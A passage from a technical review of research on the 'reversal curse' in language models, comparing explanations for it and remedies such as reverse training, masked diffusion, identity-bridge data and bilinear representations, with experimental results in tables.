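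change = −η|α|²g₁ − η(α·β)g₂

In this formula, g₁ is the gradient for concept 1 and g₂ is the gradient for concept 2. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then |α|² is 2 and α·β is 1, so concept 1 receives one part of concept 2's gradient for every two parts of its own. People with similar names are likely to have overlapping activations, so facts about one Mary could interfere with facts about another.

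A model that scores 0.0 percent cannot get worse, so Wang and Sun tested this idea in a modified network built to use matching representations for subjects and answers. It could reverse facts, but its score fell from 0.86 in the shallowest version to 0.23 in the deepest, as expected if the interference builds up from layer to layer. The score also fell as more entities shared each part of a name. Adding a layer that in effect stored each name separately restored much of the lost performance. Widening the network instead, to nearly the same number of parameters, helped only a little, so a lack of capacity was not the main problem. The storage layer did not help an ordinary transformer, which suggests that inconsistency is a bigger obstacle than interference.

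### What would tell the explanations apart

Failure after forward-only training fits both accounts. A model that has seen no fact in both orders has had no chance to learn how a relation and its inverse are connected, and one shared vector per person would not supply that connection. To distinguish the accounts, an experiment needs to include many facts in both orders.

There, the general weight-asymmetry account predicts that reversal will fail however the model represents people, while the binding account predicts that it will succeed when each person has a single representation. The result with one vector per concept supports the binding account and weakens the broader claim that ordinary next-token training cannot produce reversal. It does not contradict the theorems, because in that experiment the token vectors were learnable and the relation could influence the answer.

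The 24-layer network that Zhu and colleagues trained also had one token per entity and some pairs in both orders, but it still failed. However, it had only 140 such pairs, compared with thousands of entities in Wang and Sun's experiment, and the length of training and other settings also differed. The amount of data may therefore explain part of the disagreement. Varying the number of helper facts in one network, first with one-token and then with two-token names, would show whether it does. Wang and Sun made one such comparison, with 50,000 entities in the first group each time. Their models reached a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.95 with one vector per concept, and 0.0 percent accuracy with two-token names. This is the strongest evidence for their account, since a shortage of data cannot explain the second result.

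The binding account also predicts that the form of names should matter, a factor that the asymmetry theorems do not include. With the remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, a pretrained model reversed facts best with one-token names and worst with three-token names. This result fits the prediction, but longer names are also harder to produce without a mistake, so it is weak evidence on its own.

A more direct test would compare how an ordinary language model represents the same person as subject and as answer. If the two representations already match in a model that cannot reverse, inconsistent representations do not explain the failure. If they differ, the next step would be to push them together during training and change nothing else. The modified network comes close to this, but it also predicts representations instead of words, so we can't attribute its success to matching alone.

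The weight asymmetry and binding accounts are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Weight asymmetry describes what happens when the two directions of a fact depend on separate weights, and binding offers a reason why they would be separate in a model that reads and writes names. Binding contradicts only the stronger claim that the weights must be separate in any model trained to predict the next token.

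### When a step on one statement helps with another

The same reasoning applies to any pair of statements. A training step changes the parameters θ to reduce the loss on one prediction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* gives the effect of a forward step on the reverse loss, for small η:

change in reverse loss ≈ −η ∇L(reverse)·∇L(forward)

Training on the forward direction lowers the reverse loss if the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions, and leaves it unchanged if they are orthogonal. In the three-token model, the inner product of the gradients contains the factor a·b, so it is zero when a and b are orthogonal. Applied to X and "not X", the same formula describes whether learning that X is true makes the model less confident in its negation.

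In masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, the gradients for the two directions do align. If "A is B" is in the training data and A is hidden, the model learns to predict A from a B to its right. The reversed question requires predicting A from a B to its left. In a one-layer model of this kind, the same weight can link B to A in both cases, and position affects only how much attention B receives. A gradient step on one prediction then also improves the other.

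The experimenters trained such a model on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its uppercase partner, then asked for the lowercase letter with the order switched. Accuracy was between 34 and 56 percent, depending on sequence length, compared with 0.00 percent for a one-layer autoregressive model. Predicting in both directions was only part of the reason, since accuracy also depended on how the model represented position. When the experimenters added position information to the token vectors themselves, which makes the stored link depend on position, accuracy on ten-token sequences fell from 43.1 to 11.5 percent. A third method, which adjusts attention by distance alone, raised it to 99.8 percent. The training sequences and objective were the same in all three cases.

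The letter pairs have no meaning, so the model had no relation to invert and could succeed by ignoring order. Ignoring order would be a mistake for "a robin is a bird". Zhu and colleagues raise the same objection to a loss function that treats both directions alike, since a model trained that way on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John". The formula for the change in loss has no term for whether two statements are equivalent. Equivalence affects what the model learns only if the statements' shared parameters happen to reflect it, and shared parameters can just as easily link statements that do not follow from each other.

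## Remedies for the reversal curse and what each must add

Several methods enable models to answer reversed questions that they can't answer after ordinary fine-tuning. Some add the reversed statements to the training data. Others change what the model has to predict or how it represents people and relations so that learning one direction affects the other. The difference matters for coherence training because a remedy that needs the reverse of every fact in the data still requires the developer to cover every instance of the constraint.

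### Adding the missing form to the data

The simplest remedy is to train the model on text in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, add a reversed copy of each training text and train an ordinary autoregressive model on the shuffled mix. For example, "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise". They treat the reversed text as a second language and hope that what the model learns from it will carry over to ordinary questions.

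In this example, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" keeps its word order. Golovneva and colleagues also tried reversing the order of all the words, which turns the name into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". In a third method, they cut the text into segments of random length and reversed only the order of the segments. They compared these methods on invented pairs of entities with names of two, three or five words. The training data stated every pair in the forward order and half of them in the backward order too, and they tested the models on the other half in the backward order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

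| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward text only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus text with every word reversed | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Plus reversed text with names intact | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Plus reversed segments of up to 2 words | 100.0 | 98.4 | 22.7 |
| Plus reversed segments of up to 5 words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A model that has learned a name backwards must turn it around before it can answer, and longer names make this harder. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same problem with invented biographies. When the reversed biographies kept names intact, the model could give a person's full name from all six facts 99.0 percent of the time, but it could hardly ever give the last name without first writing the first name. When they reversed the order of all the words, including those in names, the model never got the full name right,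 but it gave the last name alone 99.3 percent of the time because the last name now came first. No method enabled a model to name a person from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name follows all the other facts, so the model learns to produce it from those facts together. Reverse training therefore helps with predictions much like those in the reversed text, but not with others that follow from the same facts.

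The method also works on Berglund and colleagues' facts about fictitious celebrities. After ordinary fine-tuning on name-first facts, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters never produced the right name from a description. After fine-tuning that included reversed random segments, it produced the right name 99.0 percent of the time. For description-first facts, its accuracy at producing the description when given the name rose from 4.0 to 70.0 percent. Reversal that kept only names intact raised this accuracy to just 6.0 percent, since it still scrambled the descriptions.

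The main drawback of reverse training during pretraining is that the model reads less text for the same amount of computing. Golovneva and colleagues trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text and others on 1 trillion tokens in both directions. Given ten attempts to name a parent's celebrity child, the forward-only model succeeded 3.9 percent of the time and the best reverse-trained model 10.4 percent. The latter averaged 47.6 percent on nine standard benchmarks, against 49.4 percent for the forward-only model. Reversing random segments narrowed the benchmark gap to 0.6 points but raised success at naming children only to 6.6 percent. A forward-only model trained on the same 1 trillion tokens averaged 47.5 percent on the benchmarks, so reverse training does not lower the average when the supply of text is the limit.

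Reverse pretraining might also have taught the models a general ability to reverse new facts that they read in only one order. The comparison on fictitious celebrities provides no evidence of this ability, but it also does not test for it, because the model pretrained in both directions saw the new facts in both directions during fine-tuning. That model scored 78.3 percent on reversed name-first facts, compared with 85.0 percent for a forward-pretrained model that used the same computing power and received the same fine-tuning.

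Lampinen and colleagues have a language model generate the missing forms. Their method relies on models' ability to reverse a statement in context. In one prompt, they give the model a single sentence and ask for rephrasings and inferences, with examples such as "trillips are taller than zax" and "zax are shorter than trillips". In another, they give it the whole training set and ask for everything that follows from one document combined with the rest. They then fine-tune on the original texts and the inferences together.

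To compare this with the alternatives, they scored candidate answers by the probability the model gave them. On the fictitious celebrities, a model with the training set in its prompt was nearly perfect, and augmented fine-tuning did about as well. Plain fine-tuning scored close to zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four candidate names. This model always preferred names that had appeared as answers during training. Those names presumably belonged to the celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders. If so, the helper facts taught the model which names to answer with, but not how to reverse a fact.

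On a hundred comparisons between nonsense words, such as the one about femp and glon, plain fine-tuning came closer to in-context learning, and augmented fine-tuning did best. The ranking was the same for syllogisms. A training example might state "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", and the model had to pick "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements about troff and yomp. Plain fine-tuning scored above chance, but Lampinen and colleagues suspect that word associations were partly responsible. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without drawing an inference. The same association would produce a wrong answer if the premises said "some" instead of "all".

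Their richest test used 110 real-world categories of animals and objects, with invented words for everything. Plain fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, even on reversals. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, it has a second way to connect eagles with birds. Real knowledge has many such overlaps, which is a reason to expect less severe failures outside experiments with isolated facts. Augmentation improved the results further, but every method had trouble with categories when the training data stated only which larger category they belonged to. Putting the data in the prompt hardly helped with these categories either, which suggests that augmentation can add only the implications a model manages to derive in context.

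The inferences also worked better as separate training examples than inside one document. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from a rephrased fact when the same text has already stated the fact, because the rephrasing is then easy to predict. The same would probably hold for a text that gives the probability of X and then of "not X".

With augmentation, inference happens during training instead of when a question is asked, which is what a developer of a fast, coherent predictor wants. But when the method succeeds on a reversed fact, that reversal was most likely in the training set. Success is therefore little evidence that the model can draw implications nobody generated, and there are far too many of those to write out.

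### Changing what the model has to predict

Masked training hides some of the tokens in a text and has the model fill them in. In the older form, which Google's BERT popularized in 2018, the model sees the text on both sides of each gap. Masked diffusion models extend this method to generating text. Their training hides anywhere from none to all of the tokens, and the trained model starts with a fully hidden text and fills it in over several steps. An autoregressive model can get similar practice if each training example contains a copy of the text with gaps, followed by the complete text for the model to predict.

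These methods use the original sentences but draw more predictions from each one, including A from B when the text is "A is B". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that practice at filling the gap in "___ is B" does not by itself explain success on "B is ___", although many researchers have taken these extra predictions to explain why masked models are better at reversal.

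The paper accounts for this by splitting B's contribution to the score of A into two factors:

contribution = α × Y

Y is the stored weight for the link from B to A, and α is the attention from the gap to B. In many current designs, position affects α but not Y. Suppose Y is 4, and α is 0.5 when B is on the right and 0.2 when it is on the left. B's contribution, α times Y, is then 2.0 on the right and 0.8 on the left. If training with B on the right raises Y to 6 and leaves attention unchanged, the contributions rise to 3.0 and 1.2, so the reversed question also benefits, but by 0.4 instead of 1.0.

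This works only if B still gets attention on the other side. For the most common way of encoding position, the paper proves that the attention scores on the two sides are positively correlated on average, with a correlation of at least 0.337 at distances of up to 50 tokens and the usual vector sizes. The proof assumes a particular statistical relationship between the vectors, which the researchers call an idealization that nobody has established for practical models.

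They also fine-tuned five larger models, two masked diffusion models (LLaDA and Dream) and three autoregressive ones, on facts stated in one direction. On a set of general facts, LLaDA scored 92.3 percent in the trained direction and 81.5 percent in reverse, while Dream scored 83.0 and 35.0 percent. All three autoregressive models scored above 87 percent in the trained direction but below 3 percent in reverse. On facts about parents and children, the diffusion models answered between 44 and 54 percent of the reversed questions correctly, and the best autoregressive model answered 15.9 percent. Dream's results may have been less consistent because its makers converted it from an autoregressive model.

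The parents and children are real people, so pretraining may have supplied some of the answers. But pretraining cannot easily explain all of them, because LLaDA's probability for the correct reversed answer rose steadily while the model trained on the forward facts alone. Masking does not always prevent the reversal curse, since Golovneva and colleagues cite earlier work in which models like BERT still showed it. To use this remedy in full, a developer must either give up the standard way of pretraining language models or add masked copies to the fine-tuning data.

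### Changing how the model represents facts

The *identity bridge* of Ma and colleagues adds training sentences that seem uninformative, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". It keeps next-token prediction and never shows the model a reversed fact. In the one-layer transformer, the added sentences change which weight matrix is simplest, as measured by the nuclear norm, so the block from husbands to wives is no longer empty.

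A single couple is enough to see how. Let the weight from Alice to Bob be 1, since the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, and let x be the unknown weight from Bob to Alice. With the other two weights at zero, the nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0. The identity sentences require a positive weight from Alice to herself and from Bob to himself. If both are 1, the norm becomes

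√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

This is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the simplest matrix now contains the reversed link. The prompt "Bob" then supports the answers "Alice" and "Bob" equally, and adding the word "wife" makes Alice score higher, because the model's built-in vector for that relation raises the wives' scores. The calculation leaves out a lot, but Ma and colleagues prove the corresponding result for two or more couples, and a one-layer model trained on ten pairs learned all ten reversals.

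In a real language model, "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help at all. Ma and colleagues had to rewrite the data for their 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so that each couple produced three kinds of question and answer:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

The model then had to answer "The wife of Bob is?" No training example has Bob in the prompt and Alice as the answer. But the model learns that someone whose name is Bob has a wife called Alice, and that Bob's name is Bob. This is like inferring that Mike speaks Japanese because he lives in Japan and another resident of Japan speaks it.

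With the first kind of example repeated six times, the model answered about half of the reversed questions correctly. It did equally well on a version with parents and children. This is form transfer, because no couple appeared in both orders, but the transfer is fragile. Accuracy was close to 100 percent when the "names" were one-token numbers and about 10 percent for three-token names. It also depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero during training. Accuracy was 12 percent at a weight decay of 0.15, 55 percent at 0.30 and 33 percent at 0.45. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name after "wife of", answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

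Every couple in the experiment had its own bridge sentences. With this remedy, the developer does not have to write the reversal but still has to add data for each fact. Ma and colleagues did not test whether bridge sentences for some couples help with others.

Wang and Sun instead change the network, using a joint-embedding design that forces it to represent a person the same way as a subject and as an answer. A recognition module turns a name into a vector. A second module takes the vectors for "Tom Smith" and "wife" and predicts a vector for the answer. Training pulls this prediction toward the recognition module's vector for "Mary Stone", which the network also uses when a question is about her. It also pushes the prediction away from the vectors of other people and relations in the same batch.

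The test again measured instance transfer. Facts about one group of people appeared in both directions, while facts about another group appeared in only one. Wang and Sun call the network's generalization "highly non-trivial", but in deeper versions it could drop to near zero when 20 people shared each part of a name.

Reversal also let the network draw conclusions that took more steps as it learned. From "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", it can add the values to get 8, but it must then connect 8 back to Z before it can use Z in another sum. Wang and Sun built problems of this kind with roughly 400 to 6,500 facts, in which the unknown value was three steps away from the known ones. Their network, which held the facts in its weights, did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of early 2025 that were given the facts in the prompt. Ordinary transformers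 failed when they had to learn the facts in their weights.

But the design works partly because its makers knew in advance where each name ended and which person it referred to, both of which are hard to work out. The storage layer they added to keep similar names apart assumes that every name belongs to exactly one person, and Wang and Sun say it would interfere when two names mean the same thing. They describe the whole approach as specific to reversal and heavily reliant on human scaffolding. It also predicts vectors rather than words, so it is some distance from a working language model.

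### Must the model learn to predict the missing name?

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* examines what makes masked training succeed. It compares next-token training with filling in hidden words, and with the method that puts a copy with gaps before the complete sentence. In the training sentence "femp are more dangerous than glon", femp is the source and glon is the target. The reversed question, "What are glon less dangerous than?", requires the model to produce the source.

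Their largest experiment used 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, which gave 40,000 three-token sequences. They trained networks from scratch on all of these except 200 reversals. For facts in ordinary sentences, they fine-tuned a 340-million-parameter version of BERT and Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. All the training sets included other facts in both directions. Next-token training still scored close to zero in reverse, while masked training gave the following percentages.

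| Facts | Filling in hidden words | Copy with gaps, then full sentence | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token sequences | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column matters most. When the researchers hid only the relation and the target, always leaving the source visible, the models could not reverse a single fact, even though they still saw both entities and used context from both sides. In the method with two copies, the model had to write the source in the full sentence, but it could copy it from the first version. Producing a name evidently helps only when the model has to recall it. The differences between the two middle columns mean less, because in the last two rows they compare BERT with a larger and very different model.

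The researchers then varied which parts of the three-token sequences they hid during training. With the two-copy method, accuracy was above zero whenever the source was sometimes hidden. Filling in hidden words worked reliably only when training sometimes hid the source and sometimes the target. In another test, they hid the source and the relation but never the target, then asked the model to complete the sentence in its original order. It scored zero, even though it had read the target in every training example and used it to predict the rest.

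The successful models had learned the direction of the relation, not just that two names go together. The researchers tested this with prompts such as "glon are more dangerous than", which a model relying on loose association would falsely complete with "femp". The successful models never gave that answer.

The researchers conclude that such models probably store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. They recorded the activity inside the network at the point where it produces an answer, for 20 facts and their reversals. If the two directions shared a representation, their patterns should have been closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts, but they were far apart. A constant shift might still have connected them, as when a single vector leads from many countries to their capitals. To test this, the researchers subtracted each reversed pattern from its forward pattern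 and trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. With the two-copy method, the classifier could not distinguish a reversal from an unrelated fact. With hidden words, it could not distinguish a reversal from another fact about the same source.

That conclusion is weaker than the one about prediction because, as the researchers note, a linear classifier would miss a more complicated connection. It is also weaker because the forward pattern has to lead to "glon" and the reversed pattern to "femp", so the two would differ even in a model that computed both from a single stored fact. In the joint-embedding design, the pattern for "Tom's wife" should resemble Mary's vector and the pattern for "Mary's husband" should resemble Tom's, so the patterns would be far apart even though the same two vectors produce both answers.

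The identity bridge and the joint-embedding design also seem to contradict the finding about prediction. In the researchers' strict version, training must require the model to predict the source from the target and the relation. Ma and colleagues never train their model to predict Alice from Bob, yet it answers half of the questions in that direction. Wang and Sun's model also learns to reverse facts without being trained to predict Tom from Mary, if that is the missing direction. So the strict version holds for the masked models in the experiment but not for every way of training.

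A weaker version is still possible, in which the model must have been trained to produce the source as the answer to some question. In the training data for the identity bridge, Alice is the answer to "The wife of Alice's husband is?" In Wang and Sun's data, each person takes part in facts about six relations, and the network sees each fact in a randomly chosen direction. If Tom belongs to one pair per relation and is the subject in the first, the probability that he is the answer in at least one of the other five is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 percent. Almost everyone whose name is the correct answer on the test has therefore been an answer in training, though to a different question. Having been an answer cannot be sufficient in an ordinary language model, because "The name of Alice is Alice" also has Alice as its answer, and training on it did not help.

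The idea of two entries also fits the identity bridge. In the one-layer model, the forward and reversed links occupy different blocks of the weight matrix, and training on the bridge sentences fills the second block without any example of the reversal. Likewise, in the account of masked diffusion, the weight Y is used for the link from B to A in either word order, but the link from A to B has its own weight. A model can thus acquire a second entry through shared structure as well as through direct training. Only the joint-embedding design was built to make both directions depend on the same representations, and nobody has published the same measurements on it.

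One experiment could test whether either the strict or the weak version of the claim is general. It would train the joint-embedding network on a test group whose members appear only as subjects, never as answers, and then ask for their names. The network already learns a vector for each member by reading, so it might succeed. If it failed, a model would need practice at producing each name before it could answer a reversed question with that name, even with matching representations.

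## How much data it takes to learn that a relation is symmetric or has an inverse

With enough examples, ordinary next-token training can teach a model that "son" is the inverse of "father". The best evidence comes from a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues (separate from the 2024 proofs of weight asymmetry by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues), which trained models on invented family trees. After training on thousands of families described in both directions, the models could invert a fact stated in the prompt almost perfectly. But as the number of families grew further, they got worse at answering questions about facts in their weights.

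### Family trees with one direction or both

Each tree has three people. Two of them have an inverse relation, such as father and son or husband and wife, and two have a symmetric relation, such as friend. Each person also has a job. The text for a training tree contains seven facts because it states both relations in both directions. The text for another 500 trees, used for evaluation, states each relation in only one direction, so it contains five facts.

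A program turned each tree into paragraphs, usually ten, by picking one of four phrasings for every fact and shuffling the sentences. Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on all this text, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about the training trees. They kept the evaluation trees fixed while increasing the number of training trees up to 200,000, and gave the models three tests.

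| Test | Where the model finds "A is the father of B" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a stated fact | Training text | "Who is the father of B?" |
| Inference from a stored fact | Training text | "Who is the son of A?" |
| Inference in context | The prompt, about people the model has never seen | "B is the son of ___" |

Both inference tests measure instance transfer, since the model has seen other families in both directions. They differ in whether the fact is in the weights or in context.

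### A sudden improvement in context

A 12-layer network trained on 2,000 trees completed almost none of the in-context sentences correctly. With 5,000 trees, it correctly completed 18 percent of those with inverse relations and 34 percent of those with symmetric ones. With 10,000, it completed 95 and 97 percent. When the prompt asked a question instead, accuracy rose sharply only above 20,000 trees. It was about 85 percent at the largest sizes and still rising. Zhu and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions.

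The change inside the network was less abrupt. Zhu and colleagues applied the output layer to the network's state after each layer, which shows what answer it would give if it stopped there. In the network trained on 2,000 trees, the average probability of the correct name rose to about 15 percent in the later layers, then fell in the last two. This suggests that the network had learned a weak version of the rule, but its final answers didn't reflect it. With 10,000 trees, the correct name began to stand out around layer 5, and its probability kept rising through the last layer.

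The number of paragraphs per tree also mattered. The table shows accuracy on in-context sentences after training on 10,000 trees.

| Paragraphs per tree | Inverse relations | Symmetric relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 97.0% |

Each extra paragraph describes the whole tree with a new template, which has its own phrasings and sentence order. It also adds text, so the comparison does not fully separate variety from volume. But Zhu and colleagues generally chose the number of passes through the data that worked best for each setting, so a model with one paragraph per tree could have made up for the smaller volume with more passes. Variety is therefore the more likely explanation. It could not replace a large number of trees, though, since with 2,000 trees in-context accuracy stayed at zero even with 100 paragraphs per tree.

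They repeated the experiment with GPT-2 small, a pretrained model from 2019 with the same 12-layer design. Before any training on the trees, it completed 6.0 percent of the sentences with inverse relations. Its accuracy rose to 20.2 percent with 10,000 trees, 35.3 percent with 20,000, 37.5 percent with 30,000 and 98.9 percent with 50,000. Accuracy on symmetric relations was within about three points of these figures at every size. Pretraining evidently did not lower the threshold, since the network trained from scratch needed only 10,000 trees to reach 95 percent.

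These thresholds apply to small networks and simple text, and Zhu and colleagues generally ran each setting only once. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 could reverse facts in context without any such training. The threshold also depends on the rule. When the model had to infer from two "father" statements that A was C's grandfather, its accuracy was near zero with 50,000 trees and 47.6 percent with 100,000.

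It is also unclear which rule the models learned. The prompt "A is the father of B. B is the son of" contains two names, and the answer is always the one missing from the second sentence. A model could pass by supplying that name without distinguishing "son" from "father". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such a shortcut could solve some of the prompts. A useful control would end the prompt with "B is the father of", where the missing name would be wrong.

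### The opposite trend for stored facts

Inference from stored facts, by contrast, became less accurate with more trees. Networks trained on 2,000 trees answered more than 95 percent of these questions correctly, even though they had almost no success in context. At 200,000 trees, accuracy was below 5 percent.

The high scores with 2,000 trees are weaker evidence of a rule than they seem. The training text contains "A is the father of B", and the test question is "Who is the son of A?" The answer is B, so the relation word changes but the names stay in the same order. In the evaluation trees, each person comes first in at most one statement about another person. A model could therefore answer correctly without using the word "son", by giving whichever name it had learned to produce after A. That would explain how the same network could score above 95 percent here and close to zero in context.

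If so, the later fall may have happened because the models stopped remembering the evaluation families, so it does not mean that they lost a rule. Recall of stated facts also fell toward zero as the number of trees grew, and deeper networks did better. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the network was too small to memorize so many people.

A lack of repetition is unlikely to be the cause, since even with 100,000 trees the best run made about 1,000 passes through the text. The amount of information is not obviously too large either. Each name combines three parts drawn from pools of 100, and there are 300 possible jobs, so about 88 bits are enough to specify a tree. 200,000 trees therefore need 17.5 million bits, while the 12 layers contain more than 80 million weights. With that many trees, roughly 6,000 people share each first name, so interference between similar names may be a bigger obstacle,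 as Wang and Sun's entanglement account would predict.

Other results separate the two abilities. Networks with two layers reached about 85 percent in context but stayed near zero on stored facts, however many trees they were trained on. In a 12-layer network trained on 20,000 trees, the in-context ability appeared after about 20 passes through the data, before the ability to answer from stored facts.

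### Why a rule that works in context may not organize stored facts

A likely explanation is that a training tree states both directions in the same paragraph. When the model reaches the end of "B is the son of", it has often already read "A is the father of B", so it can predict the next name by finding B in the earlier sentence and copying the name that goes with it. This works for any family, so it becomes more useful as the number of families grows, and it also solves the in-context test.

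But it works only if the earlier sentence is there to copy from. If the prompt contains only the question "B is the son of who?", the model must recall "A is the father of B" before it can apply the rule. Because the question mentions only B, recalling that fact would require the link from B to A, which forward training leaves out.

When Zhu and colleagues trained a diffusion model for comparison, they guarded against a similar shortcut by splitting three-quarters of its training text into single sentences and partial paragraphs, so that it could not always fill a gap by looking at the matching statement. They do not report doing this for the autoregressive models. Doing so might show whether those models would store facts differently if they had fewer chances to copy.

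Allen-Zhu and Li found the same separation in tasks that don't involve reversal. They gave each of 100 university majors a "luckiness" score and asked models which of two invented people had studied the luckier major. The models could already name almost everyone's major. After training on examples with 50,000 people, the models answered questions about other people with 99.6 percent accuracy if they first wrote down the two majors. Without this step, their accuracy was 53.9 percent, compared with a baseline of 50.5 percent. Mixing in training examples that included the majors raised accuracy on direct answers only to 55.0 percent.

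So learning to use a fact once it is written down did little to help the models use it directly. They did learn to apply a simpler operation to stored facts, though it took many examples. To say whether someone was born in an even-numbered month, the model only has to sort 12 months into two groups. Accuracy on new people was 60.4 percent after training on 2,500 people, 75.9 percent after 10,000 and 95.3 percent after 50,000.

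### Reversed questions still fail

Zhu and colleagues also asked about each fact in both orders. After training on "A is the father of B", the models did far better on "A is the father of who?" than on "Who is the father of B?" The gap appeared for both stated and inferred facts.

At best, the models answered about half of the reversed questions about stated relations. This is much better than the zero that Berglund and colleagues found, but a model that knew only which three people were in the tree, and guessed between the other two, would also get half right. Shuffling the sentences often puts B's name before A's somewhere in a paragraph, which could teach the model which people are in the same tree.

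Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to order bias rather than ignorance of what the relations mean. They point out that the gap was about as large for "friend", which has no separate inverse word to learn, as for "father" and "son". The gap was nearly absent for jobs, which the training text stated in both orders, and in the diffusion model.

Recall of stated facts is better evidence than the comparison with "friend", which is inconclusive because a model might not know that friendship goes both ways. The question "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation word as the training sentence and requires no inference, yet the models did much worse on it than on questions in the original order. This supports order bias as a cause of the failure, but it doesn't show that the models understood inverse relations, because they could have answered the forward questions by association.

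### Families with the parents left out

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, report a clearer success with stored facts in reversed order. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, linked by eight relations. For half of the families, the training text gave all 36 facts. For the other half, it left out the 12 facts about who someone's father or mother was but kept the matching facts about sons and daughters. For example, a model would be trained on the fact that Jacob's son was Dalton and then tested on who Dalton's father was.

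The experiment used 12-layer autoregressive networks trained from scratch, with nine settings of weight decay and three random seeds per setting. All 27 networks learned the training facts perfectly. Those with weight decay below 1.0 consistently failed the reversed test. At higher settings, some answered almost every question correctly and others still failed, even when they differed only in random seed. Strong weight decay therefore made reversal possible but did not guarantee it.

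Kim and colleagues' explanation is that weight decay favors a general structure over memorizing each fact separately. The identity bridge also depended on weight decay, but the settings that helped were much lower.

To find out what structure the successful networks had learned, Kim and colleagues took the vectors for two people from inside a network and scored each relation with a bilinear formula:

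score = sᵀMo

Here s is the vector for the subject, o is the vector for the other person and M is the matrix for the relation. As in the earlier calculation about Tom and Mary, Mᵀ, the transpose of M, represents the inverse relation, so if M represents "husband", Mᵀ represents "wife".

Suppose Emily's husband is Curtis, with Emily's vector (1, 0) and Curtis's (0, 1), and let M have a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then the score for Curtis as Emily's husband is 1, and the score for Emily as Curtis's husband is 0. With M transposed, the score for Emily as Curtis's wife is 1, so the same two vectors and one matrix represent the fact in both directions. Relations can also be combined by multiplying their matrices. For example, the matrices for "husband" and "mother" give one for "father".

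Kim and colleagues fitted these matrices on 125 families and tested them on 125 others. In a network that passed the reversed test, the matrices identified the right relative more than 95 percent of the time in the best of layers 6 to 9, compared with about a third by chance. Their transposes and products also worked well. These results did not hold in a network that failed the test. The method requires the same vector to represent a person as both subject and object, which fits Wang and Sun's view that consistent representations make reversal possible.

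### Does changing one fact change what follows from it?

If the two directions of a fact share a representation, changing one should also change the other. Kim and colleagues tested this by changing a woman's husband to another man from the same family. They fine-tuned part of a single layer on the new statement alone, then asked about facts that should change with it: the new husband's wife, his children and the children's father. They made 50 separate edits per network and tried each of the 12 layers.

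Networks learned the new statement almost perfectly whether or not they could reverse facts. Editing an early layer usually changed the related facts too in networks that could reverse facts, but the change hardly spread at all in the others. The networks that could reverse facts also preserved unrelated facts better. Across networks, the best accuracy of the bilinear matrices predicted how far edits spread, with an R² of 0.939.

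The edited families came from the half with all 36 facts, so even the unsuccessful networks had learned to answer correctly in both directions before the edit. When the edit changed one answer, the other no longer agreed with it. Storing both forms of a fact is therefore not enough to keep them consistent as the model learns something new. The masked models in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* may have the same weakness, since they seem to store the two directions separately, but the researchers did not test them with edits.

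The correlation does not prove that the bilinear structure causes edits to spread, since both could depend on something else that the successful networks learned. Some of the spread would also be a mistake outside this data, where a woman's new husband does not become the father of her existing children. In these families every child's father is the mother's husband, so the successful networks updated the father as well, following a regularity in the training data that is not a logical rule.

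### Which differences could explain the outcomes?

The table compares these successes with the earlier tests. "Reversed" means the model had to produce the name that came first in the statement it learned.

| Experiment | Examples in both directions | Tested fact | Name order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues, celebrities | 30 facts | Weights | Reversed | About 0% |
| Berglund and colleagues, instructions | 1,000 pairs | Weights | Reversed | Below 7% |
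| Hanlin Zhu and colleagues | 140 pairs | Weights | Reversed | Chance |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 50,000 people | Weights | Reversed | Near 0% |
| Wang and Sun, two-token names | 50,000 entities | Weights | Reversed | 0.0% |
| Wang and Sun, one vector per entity | 2,500–100,000 entities | Weights | Reversed | Reciprocal rank 0.81–0.98 |
| Zhu and colleagues, new people | 10,000 trees | Prompt | Reversed | 95–97% |
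| Zhu and colleagues, stored facts | 2,000 trees | Weights | Same | Above 95% |
| Zhu and colleagues, stored facts | 200,000 trees | Weights | Same | Below 5% |
| Kim and colleagues | 500 families | Weights | Reversed | Near 100% in some runs |

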